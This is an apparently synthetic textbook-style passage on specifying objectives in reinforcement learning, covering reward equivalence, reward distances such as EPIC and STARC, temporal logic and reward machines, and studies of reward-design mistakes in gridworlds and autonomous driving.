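Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, γ₁ is the discount on that step's transition, and so on. A discount of 0 on one transition removes all later rewards from the objective. This ends the run for the purposes of the objective, while the learner continues from the next state, so designers don't have to add a special final state to the environment. As Abel and Ho note, Bowling and colleagues' theorem about the reward hypothesis also lets the discount vary by transition.

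White shows why the discount should depend on the transition, not just the state. Three squares stand in a row, and every step gives a reward of -1. Moving right from square 3 completes the task and returns the learner to square 1. If the discount is 0 for that move and 1 for all others, the returns are correct. If the discount is instead 0 whenever the learner enters square 1, moving left from square 2 also appears to complete the task. Moving left then gives a return of -1, while going right gives -2, so the learner moves left.

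White tested the same choices with a taxi that had to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. Each step carried a penalty of 1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off. Turning added a small penalty, which doubled with a passenger on board. White treated the pickup as the end of a subtask and calculated the best policy for different discounts.

With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi minimized its turns on the way to the passenger, ignored the turns that would follow, and earned a total reward of −8 for the trip. With a discount of 0.1, later negative rewards still counted a little, so the taxi arrived facing a more useful direction and scored −7.7. When White applied the zero discount to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi never delivered anyone. It kept leaving and re-entering that square because each return cut off the negative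 rewards from the rest of the trip. This loop is like the bicycle's, but the discount caused it rather than a bonus.

### When two rewards are equivalent

Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment with a given discount, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of multiplication by a positive number, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average.

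Two reward functions can be equivalent under one set of transition probabilities but not under another. Suppose a sorting machine drops each parcel into the left or right bin with equal probability. A reward of 4 for the left bin and 0 for the right is then equivalent to a reward of 2 for either, because both average 2. If a mechanic adjusts the machine so that 90% of parcels go left, the first reward function gives 3.6 on average and the second still gives 2. If sorting by hand gives 3, using the adjusted machine is better under the first function, but sorting by hand is better under the second.

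A weaker kind of equivalence requires only that the best actions stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change that preserves them. Alice can give each state any new value, as long as she chooses rewards that make the best actions achieve those values exactly and all other actions fall short, by any amount. This is why three reward functions in the earlier gridworld could all make the shortest route best, though only some made burning worse than idling.

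### What behavior reveals about a reward

Equivalence limits what anyone can learn about a reward by watching behavior. Researchers often try to infer a reward function from an expert's actions or from people's comparisons of runs. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of data can distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains ambiguous for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply:

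| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An expert who takes all the best actions and no others | Any change that preserves the best actions |
| An expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to steps that no run can reach |
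| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Changes to steps that are impossible |

An imperfect expert reveals more than a perfect one. The model in the second row, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's value relative to the best action and β measures how reliable the expert is. With two actions and β = 1, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time if the gap in value is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. A perfect expert takes the better one every time in both cases, so its choices don't show how large the gap is.

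Noise helps with comparisons for the same reason. If Alice always ranks run A above run B and B above run C, her rankings don't show whether she would prefer B to an even chance of A or C. Bob needs to know this in an environment with any randomness. However, the extra information from noise depends on the model of mistakes being right. Real people don't err exactly as the model assumes, and datasets are finite.

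Ambiguity about the reward is often harmless. If Alice only wants the best policy in the environment where she collected the data, she can use any reward function that gives the correct best actions. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. An observer who watches experts use the old sorting machine cannot tell whether they value the left bin at 4 and the right at 0, or both at 2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in general that data which cannot rule out S′-redistribution place no limit on the expected reward for an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment.

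### Measuring the distance between rewards

A learned reward function will almost always be slightly wrong, so requiring it to be exactly equivalent to the intended one is too strict. Designers need to know how wrong it is. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't measure this, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its values greatly but preserves the ranking, and negating a function whose values are tiny barely changes them but reverses the ranking.

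Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC that first removes the effect of shaping. It replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. The random draws come from fixed distributions. If R includes a shaping reward, all the terms containing Φ cancel. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions. It is 0 when ρ = 1 and 1 when ρ = −1.

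EPIC ignores the environment's transition probabilities, so it also compares rewards on steps that can't happen. A learned reward function may be very inaccurate on such steps because its training data never included them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) therefore proposes DARD, a version that uses the transition probabilities.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of measures that also ignore S′-redistribution. To compare two reward functions, one version takes any fixed policy π and calculates its values V^π under each function. It replaces each reward with the average of R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) over the possible next states, then scales the two resulting functions to the same size and measures the distance between them.

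Suppose a commuter chooses among three routes every day and always returns to the same state. One reward function gives the routes 3, 2 and 1. If π picks a route at random, the calculation subtracts the average, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. Rewards of 103, 102 and 101 leave the same numbers, so their distance from the first function is 0. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 are at distance 1, the maximum. Rewards of 3, 1 and 2 are at distance 0.5 if distance is the usual geometric one, halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1. They have the same best route as the first function, but a learner that settles for their second-best route will take the third route, which is the worst under the first function.

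When a learner improves its policy according to the wrong reward function, a small STARC distance between that function and the right one guarantees a small loss for the designer, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC distances up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property under their definition of loss, and its own guarantee covers only optimal policies. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC or DARD did.

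These guarantees apply to one environment and one discount. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities may still prefer EPIC. A more basic limit is that all these measures compare one reward function with another, so Alice can use them to find how close Bob's reward is to the true one only if somebody has the true one.

### Rewards for limited learners

If Bob could always find the best policy, Alice would have no reason to train him on anything but the true reward. Real learners have limited time, memory and foresight. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto examined what this means for reward in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They gave the designer a separate objective, called fitness, and looked for the reward function that leads a particular learner L to the highest fitness:

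$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{fitness of } L \text{ when it learns from } R]$$

In one of their experiments, a learner in a gridworld had to find food and water. Its fitness depended only on how long it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function they found also favored not being thirsty. A learner with enough time could discover that drinking makes eating possible, but a reward for drinking helped a learner whose life was short.

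Jonathan Sorg, working with Singh and Lewis, extended the argument in 2010 to learners with other limits, such as planning only a few steps ahead. If a planner looks two moves ahead and the only reward is at a goal five moves away, every plan it considers returns 0, so it has no reason to move forward. With potential-based shaping, a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, and no discounting, two moves forward return 2, so the planner heads for the goal. The shaping helps because the potential at the point where the plan stops stands in for the rewards beyond it. That potential is the same leftover term that made the wrong final state win in Grześ's example.

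An agent with other limits may need a reward that changes the ranking of policies. Suppose a delivery robot can take a 10-step path beside a ditch or a 14-step detour. Each step carries a penalty of 1. On each step beside the ditch, the robot has a 2% chance of sliding in, which adds a penalty of 100 and ends the run, but its planner assumes that it never slides. When the robot is trained on the true reward, its planner estimates a return of −10 for the ditch path and −14 for the detour. The robot therefore takes the ditch path, where its true return averages about −27. If Alice adds an extra penalty of 1 for each step beside the ditch, the estimates become −20 and −14, and the robot takes the detour and gets a true return of −14.

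Bahrpeyma places Sorg's work among methods that automate this search by adjusting the reward according to measured performance on the task. The designer still needs a separate statement of the task to measure performance against, and a reward tuned to one algorithm may be wrong for another. A change in the environment can also make the tuned reward obsolete. If new tires stop the delivery robot from sliding, Alice's extra penalty will still make it take a detour it no longer needs.

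## Logical formulas and automata as task specifications

New tires can make the delivery robot's extra penalty unnecessary without changing its task. Some researchers therefore specify a task as a logical statement that is true or false of a whole run. The learner then maximizes the probability that the statement is true.

### Linear temporal logic

The most common language for such statements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which comes from the field of checking that hardware and software behave correctly. Its basic units are propositions, simple facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". LTL joins propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and adds four operators for time:

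- ○p ("next p") is true if p is true at the following step.
- ◇p ("eventually p") is true if p is true now or at some later step.
- □p ("always p") is true if p is true now and at every later step.
- p 𝒰 q ("p until q") is true if q is true now or later and p is true at every step before that.

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, show that short formulas cover many standard reinforcement learning tasks:

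| Task | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | ◇p | Eventually reach the top |
| Balance a pole on a cart | □¬q | Never drop the pole |
| Swing up a pendulum | ◇□p | Eventually get it upright and keep it there |
| Carry a taxi passenger | ◇(p ∧ ◇q) | Pick up the passenger, then drop them off |
| Reach the flag in a gridworld | ¬q 𝒰 p | Stay out of the fire until reaching the flag |

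Suppose Alice wants a robot to fetch coffee, then deliver it, and never touch the vase. Let c mean that the robot is at the coffee machine, d that it is at the right desk, and v that it is touching the vase. Her formula is

$$\Box\neg v \;\wedge\; \Diamond(c \wedge \Diamond d)$$

The nesting sets the order of the two visits. Without it, the formula ◇c ∧ ◇d would also be true of a robot that went to the desk first and the coffee machine afterwards. "Always" covers all future time, so a robot that delivers the coffee and bumps into the vase an hour later violates the original formula. If Alice cares about the vase only during the errand, she can write ¬v 𝒰 (c ∧ (¬v 𝒰 d)), which forbids bumping into the vase only until the coffee is delivered.

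### A reward machine for the errand

A learner still needs a reward at each step. A reward machine, a small automaton that keeps track of progress, can provide it. The machine has a finite set of states and starts in one of them. At each step, a labelling function lists the propositions that are true, ω, and the machine uses this list and its current state u to determine its next state and the reward:

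$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \omega_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \omega_t)$$

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, use almost the same errand as an example, with decorations in place of the vase. Their machine has four states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Touches the vase | Failed | 0 |
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
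| Has coffee | Touches the vase | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the desk | Delivered | 1 |
| Delivered or failed | Anything | No change | 0 |

If none of these events happens, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is 0. The robot therefore receives 1 or 0 for reaching the desk depending on what happened earlier. A Markov reward based on the robot's position alone cannot depend on that history.

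Software can build the machine from the formula. It translates the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, then attaches a reward to reaching an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues show that this works for many languages, including regular expressions and versions of LTL for finite runs. In the worst case, the work of translation grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, though they say existing tools do well in practice. Combining tasks can also multiply the number of states, so a combination of two four-state machines may need 16 states.

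To use the machine for training, Alice adds the machine's state to the robot's. An office with 100 squares becomes an MDP with 400 states, each a pair such as "square 37, has coffee". The reward is Markov in these pairs, so ordinary algorithms apply. This adds far fewer states than remembering the robot's last ten moves would, because the machine keeps only the part of the history that matters to the errand.

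A learner that knows the machine can also learn more from each step. When a robot without coffee reaches the desk, it can work out that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee, and update its estimates for both cases. When the environment is small enough for the learner to keep a table of values, this method still converges to an optimal policy. Camacho and colleagues tested it in two gridworlds and a continuous world of moving balls, and it learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning in all three. Adding potential-based shaping calculated from the machine made it faster still in the gridworlds but did not help in the continuous world, where the learner used a neural network.

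Like the simplest gridworld reward, the four-state machine has the fault of returning 0 both for breaking the vase and for standing still forever. Alice can distinguish the two by putting a penalty on the move to "failed", but she cannot do so in the formula alone, because both runs make it false.

### Specifications that carry over

Littman and colleagues argue that reward values often have to change with the environment, while a formula can stay the same. They compare a reward function to a program that takes the environment as input and should work on every input.

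In their main example, a learner chooses between two actions. Action 1 puts it in a bad state for one step and then takes it to the goal. Action 2 leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the learner enters a different bad state and stays there forever. The task is to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without ever being in a bad state. Action 1 always enters a bad state and so never succeeds, which makes action 2 better whenever p is below 1.

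Now suppose that Alice uses a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, and a discount of 0.8. The values of the two actions are

$$V_1 = 0.8 - r, \qquad V_2 = 0.8(1-p) - 5pr$$

The 5 appears because a penalty of r at every step forever adds up to r/(1 − 0.8). If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes action 2 better. If p is 0.3, no penalty is large enough, because raising r by 1 lowers the value of action 1 by 1 and that of action 2 by 1.5. These rewards therefore can't express the task when the floor is more slippery. Under the formula ¬b 𝒰 g, where b means a bad state and g the goal, action 2 is better in both cases.

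The example is only limited evidence against rewards, because it assumes that both bad states carry the same penalty and that the learner keeps being penalized while it is stuck. If Alice ends the run at the first bad state, as White's transition-based discount allows, action 2 is better for every p below 1. This is consistent with Littman and colleagues' explanation that the formula succeeds because its automaton records whether a bad state has already occurred, so only the first one counts. The formula's advantage comes from this memory, which Alice gets automatically when she writes a formula but has to add herself when she writes a reward.

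They also tried one formula in two grids of 25 squares. The learner had to reach a red square without touching blue, then reach a green one. In the second grid, a partial wall of blue squares stood between red and green. The best policy went around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ended at red. Combining the formula with this grid gave an MDP of 98 states.

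### What finite data cannot settle

LTL has a serious drawback for learning. Suppose a learner has to stay in a good state forever, written □g, and has two actions. The first keeps it there with probability 1 at each step, and the second with probability 0.999999. If the learner always takes the first action, the formula is certainly true, but if it always takes the second, it is certain to leave the good state eventually, so the formula is true with probability 0. Yet a learner that tries the second action 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it fail. More trials would help in this case, but the failure could always be rarer, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough to tell such actions apart reliably.

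A tiny change in a transition probability can determine whether an "eventually" objective is met. If a learner repeats an action forever, it will reach the goal with probability 1 when each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but with probability 0 when each attempt has no chance. With discounted rewards, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause only small errors in value. In 2021, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal learning for general temporal-logic objectives from a finite amount of data, as did Alur and colleagues in separate work.

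This limit does not apply to formulas with a fixed deadline. If a formula's truth is settled within H steps, and the learner's estimate of what happens at each step is off by at most ε in probability, its estimate of the probability that the formula is satisfied is off by at most Hε. For an errand with a 200-step deadline, an error of 0.0001 per step adds up to at most 0.02. A rare event that could matter only after step 200 cannot affect whether the formula is satisfied.

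Littman and colleagues use a random deadline instead. In their variant, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), each temporal operator applies for a limited time and has a probability μ of expiring at each step. "Always g" then means that g holds until the operator expires. If an action keeps the learner in the good state with probability p at each step, the formula is true with probability

$$\frac{\mu p}{1-(1-\mu)p}$$

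With μ = 0.01, the operator lasts 100 steps on average. The formula is true with probability 1 when p = 1 and about 0.9999 when p = 0.999999, so two actions that are almost the same get almost the same score. The chance of expiring is the same at every step, so the learner doesn't need a clock in its state.

The random deadline also makes speed part of the task. Suppose a five-step route to the desk has a 10% risk of hitting the vase, and a fifteen-step route has none. Plain LTL gives these routes scores of 0.9 and 1. With μ = 0.05, the scores become 0.9 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.73 and 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, so the risky route scores higher. The safe route scores higher only if μ is below about 0.01. Alice again has to choose a number, and the right choice depends on the lengths of the routes in her building. The four-state reward machine has the same property, since a discount of 0.95 gives the same two values.

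### Comparing 17 formalisms

Rewards, formulas and machines each have gaps, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows why it is difficult to find one language that covers everything. It defines an objective specification as anything that ranks all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The paper compares 17 formalisms and determines, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express the second.

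Five of them each express a task that the other four cannot:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy |
|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a formula is true |
| Reward machines | Expected discounted reward, where the reward depends on the machine's state |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | Any function of the expected return |
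| Regularized reinforcement learning | Expected return adjusted for how the policy spreads its choices among actions |

LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Each policy produces a single run, and the formula is either true or false of that run, so at least two of the three must tie. A Markov reward can give them returns of 1, 2 and 3. Limit average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only in the first thousand steps, since those steps make up a vanishing share of an endless run. A nonlinear function of the return can give the same score to every policy with at least a 50% chance of success, whereas a score that averages over runs always increases with the chance of success.

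Reward machines cannot reproduce the discontinuities of LTL objectives. A tiny change in a policy changes its expected discounted reward only slightly, but it can reduce the probability of satisfying an LTL objective, such as staying in a good state forever, from 1 to 0. This discontinuity makes LTL more expressive than reward machines in this respect, but it also makes LTL objectives harder to learn.

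Some formalisms are more expressive than any of these five. The most expressive is a complete ranking of policies, which Alice would have to write out herself. Another lets her combine the expected returns of many reward functions in any way she likes, but its full expressiveness may require a separate reward function for every possible transition, or 400 of them with 10 states and 4 actions. The paper concludes that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. It proves the gaps in expressiveness, but the intractability of the most expressive formalisms is only a conjecture.

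The comparison covers only policies that choose an action from the environment's current state, which leaves out much of what reward machines are for. If the coffee machine is at the left end of a corridor and the desk at the right, a robot that starts in the middle has to go left through some squares and later go right through the same ones. It can do this reliably only if it remembers whether it has the coffee. Many of the results, but not all, also hold for policies with memory.

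### Counting, measuring and refining

A finite automaton can't count without an upper bound, so if an order can be for any number of cups, no finite reward machine can check that the robot delivers the right number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language that can store a number and refer to it later. In the paper's test, a learner saw a number from 1 to 10 and had to visit two squares in order, then a third square that many times. It learned to do this for every number. A rival method based on counters failed for numbers above 3 because its designers had defined it only up to 3, and any other preset limit would have the same effect. With unlimited memory, however, the machine may have infinitely many states, in which case the usual guarantee that a table-based learner converges no longer holds. Donnelly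 and colleagues kept the number of states finite in their experiments.

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace the automaton with a neural network trained to predict from the history of a run whether it will satisfy the specification. A second network uses the first one's internal features to choose actions. On a gridworld task that required doing one job n times and then another job n times, four of five training runs reached n = 9 and the fifth reached only 1. A method based on an automaton reached 2, even though its automaton had 137 states and could count to 15. On an LTL task for a simulated four-legged robot, the new method's average reward was higher (0.091 against 0.072), but the gap was smaller than the variation in the older method's results. Brozovich and colleagues prove that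 the features can replace the automaton's state if the predictions are accurate and each stage of the task has a clearly different chance of success. Their method still needs a program that checks whether a finished run satisfied the specification.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) makes the propositions more expressive. In ordinary LTL, "the robot is at the shelf with the right box" is a single symbol, and a programmer has to write code that decides when it is true. The paper replaces such symbols with first-order formulas, which can contain arithmetic and other data. A designer can write directly that the robot is less than a distance r from a point, that the box's label is H123 and that the box weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition at each step. The full language is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always tell whether a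 formula can be satisfied. Olivieri and colleagues therefore disallow comparisons between a quantity's current and next values, which they consider unnecessary for rewards.

They tested the language on driving tasks in a simulated parking lot, where the learner received a reward only for completing the whole task. A richer language makes a task easier to write, but the learner still has to complete it a first time, and standard training failed on the harder tasks. The best method reused experience in two ways: it computed the result each step would have had in every other state of the automaton, and it treated the place where a failed run ended as if that had been the goal. On one task, only this combination learned a successful policy.

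A formula can also be correct but too coarse to guide learning. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which looks for the part of a task where a learner keeps failing and tightens the specification there. It can shrink a target area, enlarge a forbidden one, add a waypoint, restrict the starting area for a stage or open another route through existing waypoints. The paper proves that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original.

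In a nine-room building where part of the target area was a trap, AutoSpec removed the trap from the target and raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Adding a waypoint to a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to 60%, and training took 390 seconds instead of 240. But AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. With a learning algorithm that spread training across all parts of the task at once, the agent never completed some parts, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

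The proof guarantees that any run satisfying the refined formula also satisfies Alice's original formula, but that formula may not express what she wants. AutoSpec shrinks a target to the area around the places that successful runs reached. If the region Alice draws for "the office" includes the corridor outside the door, and the robot never gets past the corridor, the refined target will be the corridor.

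### Deciding when "delivered" is true

All these methods depend on the labelling function, which connects the symbols in a formula to what the robot observes. In a gridworld, a programmer can write "the robot is at the desk" as a pair of coordinates. A robot with a camera receives millions of pixel values, and somebody has to decide which images show a delivery. The solver that Olivieri and colleagues use can evaluate a distance or a weight only if the robot's state already contains positions and weights. This dependence also limits the claim that formulas carry over between environments. Alice can reuse "never touch the vase" in a new building, but she may need a new detector for the vase.

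Labelling errors can be especially harmful in a temporal formula, because a single error can determine the result. Suppose a detector wrongly reports contact with the vase on 1% of steps. A robot that never touches the vase has only about a 13% chance of completing a 200-step errand without a false alarm, and one false alarm keeps the reward machine in "failed" for the rest of the run.

A robot can learn the labels from examples. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, trained a neural network to predict labels such as "the red box is lifted", using recorded runs in which every step was labelled correctly. The learner could then calculate its own rewards from any reward machine that used those labels. In a gridworld that it saw as images, three tasks had a definite end. The learner completed two of them every time and the third 94% of the time. A simulated robot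 arm learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no recorded run had involved more than one box. It did less well at finding and lifting a box that might be in a closed drawer, averaging 0.61 out of 1. When networks instead learned to predict the reward for each whole task, without separate labels, the arm scored 0 on every task.

These results suggest that learning a few symbols and combining them takes less data than learning each task as a whole. But the researchers had already defined each symbol in the program that produced the labels in their simulators. Li and colleagues point out that a formal language is unambiguous only if its propositions are, and that a mismatch between the robot's interpretation and the human's can still cause harmful behavior. The coffee errand has such a mismatch. In Alice's formula, c means the robot is at the coffee machine and d means it is at the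 desk, so a robot that visits both with an empty cup satisfies the formula.

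## How people write reward functions and the mistakes they make

Alice left the cup out of her coffee formula because she pictured a normal errand when she wrote it. Researchers have studied how often real designers make mistakes like this, mostly in reward functions. A designer usually writes a reward, trains a learner on it, watches what happens and adjusts the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

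In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to designing rewards by trial and error. They argue that the reward is part of the problem, so a designer who edits it until an algorithm succeeds is changing the problem to suit one solution. They accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when the learner's behavior has taught her something new about what she wants.

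### Fitting a reward to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested the practice in a version of the food-and-water gridworld that Singh, Lewis and Barto used. Food is in one corner and water in another. Each run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the learner can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. As in the original, it cannot eat while thirsty, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

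They call a reward function overfit if it works well with the algorithm used to design it but poorly elsewhere, much as a statistical model can fit its training data and fail on new data. Let M be the task metric, D₁ the algorithm, settings and environment used during design, and D a wider range of them. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_1] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_2]$$

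To see how often results carry over, Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each of the four numbers and removed combinations that obviously made endless drinking the best policy, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm, ten times on each and ranked them by the task metric. Then they changed a setting and ranked them again.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the two rankings of rewards had a tau of 0.07. Ties aside, they agreed on only about 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards, when chance would give 50. Other changes to the discount factor or the learning rate gave values from 0.04 to 0.12. A comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards gave values from −0.08 to 0.25.

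One reward function gave 0.1 when the learner was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 training runs, or 400,000 steps, the learner was not hungry for about 94,000 steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Overfitting may not explain all of this, because changing the discount can change the task itself, and random variation between training runs pushes rank correlations toward zero. But changing the learning rate doesn't change the task, and it still gave a tau of only 0.11. The largest differences between settings also remained when Booth and colleagues repeated those cases 1,000 times.

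These results make comparisons between algorithms harder to trust. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward function using the full algorithm, then removes one of the algorithm's components and sees the score fall. The component may be useful, or the score may have fallen because the reward was tuned for the version that included it.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same gridworld. They called the participants experts, but the group ranged from a postdoctoral researcher to advanced undergraduates, and passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify. All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

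Twenty-two of the 30 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for at least the easier positions of food and water. Fifteen of these 22 (68%) had overfit their reward by a looser test, which counted anyone who had an earlier reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000. The test didn't take into account which algorithm each participant had chosen, so we can't tell from it whether they fit the reward to that algorithm or simply picked a worse reward.

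### Judging states one at a time

Many of the rewards had the more basic problem of specifying the wrong task. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as the best possible policy. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 participants, or 53%, had written a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one version of the gridworld.

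The participants spoke aloud as they worked, which helped explain the errors. Most of them (83%) judged how good each state was and gave it a number to match. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved 1, while being both was worst and deserved −1. The result was this reward function:

| State | Task metric | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
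| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which leaves the learner always hungry but rarely thirsty. Even if it is thirsty on one step in ten, it averages a reward of 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

Suppose that the food is nine steps away, the farthest it can be in the study's smaller grid, and that the learner sets out for it but turns back as soon as it gets thirsty. On average, it gains about 5.1 in reward from walking and eating before it gets thirsty, then loses about 6.9 from becoming thirsty and walking back at −1 per step. The trip therefore loses more reward than it gains, even though the goal of the task is to eat.

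The participant judged each state separately, but the learner adds up rewards over time, so it also matters how long each state lasts and what the learner must go through to reach it. The bicycle that rode in circles resulted from a similar mistake. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues note that earlier research found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained learners through feedback.

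This is one small gridworld, and an hour is not long to design a reward. But the gridworld is much simpler than most real tasks, and with only four numbers to choose, there are few ways to make a mistake.

### How much crashing a driving reward allows

Knox and colleagues found similar problems in published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten in detail, often by writing to the researchers. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Thirteen of the 19 papers included shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaped rewards, and none of these eight stated the true reward separately or gave any guarantee that the shaping was safe.

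In their simplest test, a car either drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination or stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher return. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 for each meter of progress, so a car halfway through a one-kilometer trip has received 500. A bonus for speed adds 3, and leaving the lane subtracts 2. The penalty for crash damage is only 0.00002, so the crash returns about 501, while the parked car returns 0.

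The other two rewards ranked these trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash has to be before parking becomes the better choice. One of these rewards was for crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. With five steps per second, a successful four-second crossing returns 0.8 and a crash halfway returns −10.1. Staying still until the 20-second time limit returns −1. Driving and staying still are equally good when the probability of success, p, satisfies

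$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p)$$

This gives p ≈ 0.83, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 meters long, so driving earns more reward than staying still even if the car crashes about every 110 meters.

The stricter of the two rewards allowed about one crash per kilometer, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. To require driving even as safe as those teenagers', the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

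These figures depend on estimated route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But small corrections would not close a gap this large.

Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties small, since a learner that crashes often may respond to large ones by not driving at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good driver, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the learner improves. They also warn about the reward clipping common in Atari research, which would make a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision count no more than a reward of 1 for arriving.

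### Checking a reward against a person's rankings

The crash test compares one pair of trips. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) extends the idea to many pairs with a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks several runs, or gambles whose outcomes are runs, and the score measures how well the reward function's returns agree with that ranking. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the person and the returns order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

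Suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time returns 4 on average, more than staying parked. A person who considers that risk unacceptable would rank staying parked higher. The person's ranking of these four options matches the ranking by return on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Unlike the distances between reward functions described earlier, this score doesn't require a true reward function.

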